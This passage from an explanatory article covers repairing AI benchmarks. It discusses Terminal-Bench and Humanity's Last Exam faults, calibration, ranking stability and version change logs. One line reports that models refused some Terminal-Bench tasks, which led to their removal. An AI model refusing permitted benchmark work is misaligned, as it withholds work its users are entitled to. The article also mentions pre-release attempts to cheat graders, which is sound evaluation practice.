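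The repairs also made the models look less overconfident. Zhai and colleagues asked each model how confident it was and measured the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, called calibration error. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a 100-point scale. Most of this drop probably comes from the higher accuracy. A model that is 75% confident but right 14% of the time has a gap of 61 points. If its accuracy rises to 52% and its confidence stays the same, the gap shrinks to 23 points.

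### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and attempts to cheat its graders before release. Within months, users had filed over 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues later found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%). Eleven were already on Z.ai's list, five came from other public reports and 14 were new, with some overlap.

The faults fell into three categories. Sixteen tasks had a mismatch between the instruction and the grader, 12 depended on something outside the benchmark that had changed since release, and eight had an unsuitable environment or too few resources. Some tasks had more than one of these faults.

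AI auditors helped find the faults and propose repairs, but only maintainers could approve a change. Two strong coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, usually agreed on whether a task was faulty and on the main cause (kappa 0.80). Cheaper models were fairly consistent about which tasks to flag but poor at recognising changed dependencies (kappa 0.21 to 0.41). For those faults, Buchanan and colleagues relied on rerunning the reference solution.

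Maintainers still had to reject about four in ten of the audit's flags and find some faults by other means. On tasks from other benchmarks, the auditors missed a wrong reference answer in biology, a grader that gave varying results, and an exam question with two plausible answers. Subject experts are best placed to find faults like those in the biology answer and the exam question.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents, each a model paired with a scaffold, on both versions of the benchmark. The table gives average pass rates for some of the repaired tasks.

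| Task | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5% | 80% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instruction, environment, tests and all resource limits | 5% | 69% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Tests | 5% | 67% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instruction and memory | 15% | 67% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instruction and tests | 0% | 53% |
| install-windows-3.11 | Instruction and tests | 0% | 23% |
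| query-optimize | Instruction and time limit | 50% | 43% |
| train-fasttext | Tests | 5% | 3% |

Across all 28 tasks, the average pass rate rose from about 35% to 48%. Seventeen tasks became easier for the agents, ten became harder and one stayed the same. Some of the small changes may be due to chance. Repairing the bad graders in the first five tasks in the table accounts for about four fifths of the net gain.

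The paper's summary says that accuracy rose by over 10 percentage points, but this doesn't describe the typical agent. A gain of 13.5 points on 28 tasks is worth only about four points on a benchmark of 89. The line that Buchanan and colleagues fitted to the agents' scores gives a similar result:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score.

An agent that previously scored 40% would be expected to gain 3.7 points, and one that scored 80% would be expected to gain 5.3. The largest gain reported in the Terminal-Bench (2026) release note is 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Neither document reports any other gain of more than 10 points for a particular agent, and some agents didn't improve.

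The order of the agents changed little. The rank correlation was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), and no agent moved more than three places.

### Whether rankings are enough

If repairs mostly leave model rankings unchanged, some faults may not be worth fixing. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues that rankings hold up surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while accuracy figures don't. His essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

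The clearest evidence comes from *ImageNot* (2024), a set of images designed to be as different as possible from ImageNet while matching its size. People checked ImageNet's labels, whereas *ImageNot* selected images from the web only by comparing text with nearby captions, according to the research group's page, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). The main model designs of the ImageNet era ranked in exactly the same order when trained on the new images as they had on ImageNet.

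*Don't Label Twice* (2024), also from Hardt's group, proves that when the aim is to find the better of two classifiers on a fixed labeling budget, it is best to collect one unreliable label for each of many examples, rather than take a majority vote over several labels for each of fewer examples.

Suppose that 10% of labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, and that two classifiers are really 90% and 85% accurate. A classifier with accuracy a will appear to score

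0.9a + 0.1(1 − a),

so the measured scores are 82% and 78%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, but the better classifier is still ahead. With a budget of 3,000 labels, a researcher could instead label 1,000 examples three times each. The majority label would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the expected gap would be 4.7 points. But chance variation is 1.7 times as large with a third of the examples. Relative to that variation, the gap is about 1.5 times as clear with 3,000 examples labeled once.

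This is a useful warning against spending all of an expert's time perfecting a few tasks. It applies less well to difficult benchmarks, where faults can affect some models more than others because of memorisation and coding style. Adding an agent task is also far more expensive than adding a labelled image.

Faulty labels can also change the ranking of image classifiers. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) corrected mislabeled images in ImageNet and then increased their share of the test. With a 6% increase, the small network ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. This shows that the larger network had no advantage on the corrected images, even though it did better overall. It doesn't show that the original ranking was wrong, because the reversal depends on changing the mix of images.

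Hardt doesn't extend the argument to today's language models. In his essay, he warns that the stable rankings of the ImageNet era don't carry over to benchmarks that combine many kinds of task. On some of these, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that even benchmarks of similar skills often rank language models differently, and discuss unequal preparation for each test as a cause. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

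The two repairs with before-and-after scores support the milder claim that repairing tasks leaves the models' broad order unchanged. The seven models in the HLE-Verified table kept their order, except that the repairs separated two that had been tied. On the revised questions alone, though, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

A high rank correlation can also hide large changes among the best models. If the top five of 19 agents finished in reverse order and the rest kept their places, the correlation would still be 0.965, slightly higher than the 0.958 for Terminal-Bench. The actual changes were smaller, but a correlation across the whole list gives little assurance to someone choosing between the two best agents.

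Resource limits also complicate the comparison. When Buchanan and colleagues gave agents up to 32 times the normal time, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on the repaired benchmark than on the old one and overtook GPT-5.4. Repairing tasks also changes an agent's apparent cost. They found that almost 29% of the tokens used in failed attempts at the changed tasks went into work that the repaired version counts as solvable.

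Many decisions depend on a model's score rather than its rank. If a company required at least 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, only one of the seven models would have qualified on the original version, but three would qualify after the repairs. Repairs also change forecasts. If a forecaster expects scores to rise by two points a month, a repair that adds ten points brings every future milestone forward by five months. Ganhotra describes an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. That director needs to know what the 70% means, and the model's first-place rank doesn't help much with that.

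A rough check may be enough to show that one model is much better than another. Repairs are worth the expense when scores are used for thresholds, forecasts or comparisons between top models with similar scores. Even then, repairs may not be enough to separate the very best models. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the leading systems are so close to 100% that Dan and colleagues also released a set of 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 53% to 98%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash performed equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solved 30.

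### Versions and change records

Repairs change scores, so a score means little unless readers know which version of the benchmark it came from. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases, each tied to digital fingerprints of its tasks, and a public record of what changed. One repair won't be enough, because the software and websites that tasks depend on will keep changing.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19, and recorded the details in a change log for each task. It removed two tasks because all the latest models solved them every time, two because models refused them, two because their solutions had become public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Only the problems in the last group resemble the faults an audit looks for. Removing tasks that every model solves lowers scores, so a model can score lower on a new version even if its abilities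 and the quality of the remaining tasks haven't changed.

Smaller releases are easier to interpret. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 but updated graders, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*. In version 3.0, its developers began saving each agent's finished work so that they could grade it again after repairing a grader. Grading the same work again isolates the effect of the repair, because only the grade can change. This doesn't help when the instruction changes, since the agent might have done something different if it had read the new text.

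Scale Labs reports that the September 2026 release of the rolling version of Humanity's Last Exam includes a year of corrections based on internal checks and outside experts' feedback, and also replaces some easy questions with harder ones. The corrections should raise scores and the harder questions should lower them. Separating the two effects would require results for each question and a list of which questions changed and why.

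A short summary of a repair can also be misleading. According to the May 2026 release note, the Terminal-Bench task query-optimize had a conflict between two database languages, and the developers rewrote the task to use one. The later paper instead describes a hidden rule that the database file must stay exactly the same, which the repair added to the instruction. Both accounts may be true, but a researcher would need the old and new files to be sure.

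Ganhotra proposes a broader rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under it, anyone who publishes a ranking should report how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should publish a second score for that part. Dan and colleagues also recommend releasing every grade, which would let a reader who disagrees with the repair of a task leave it out and recalculate the scores.
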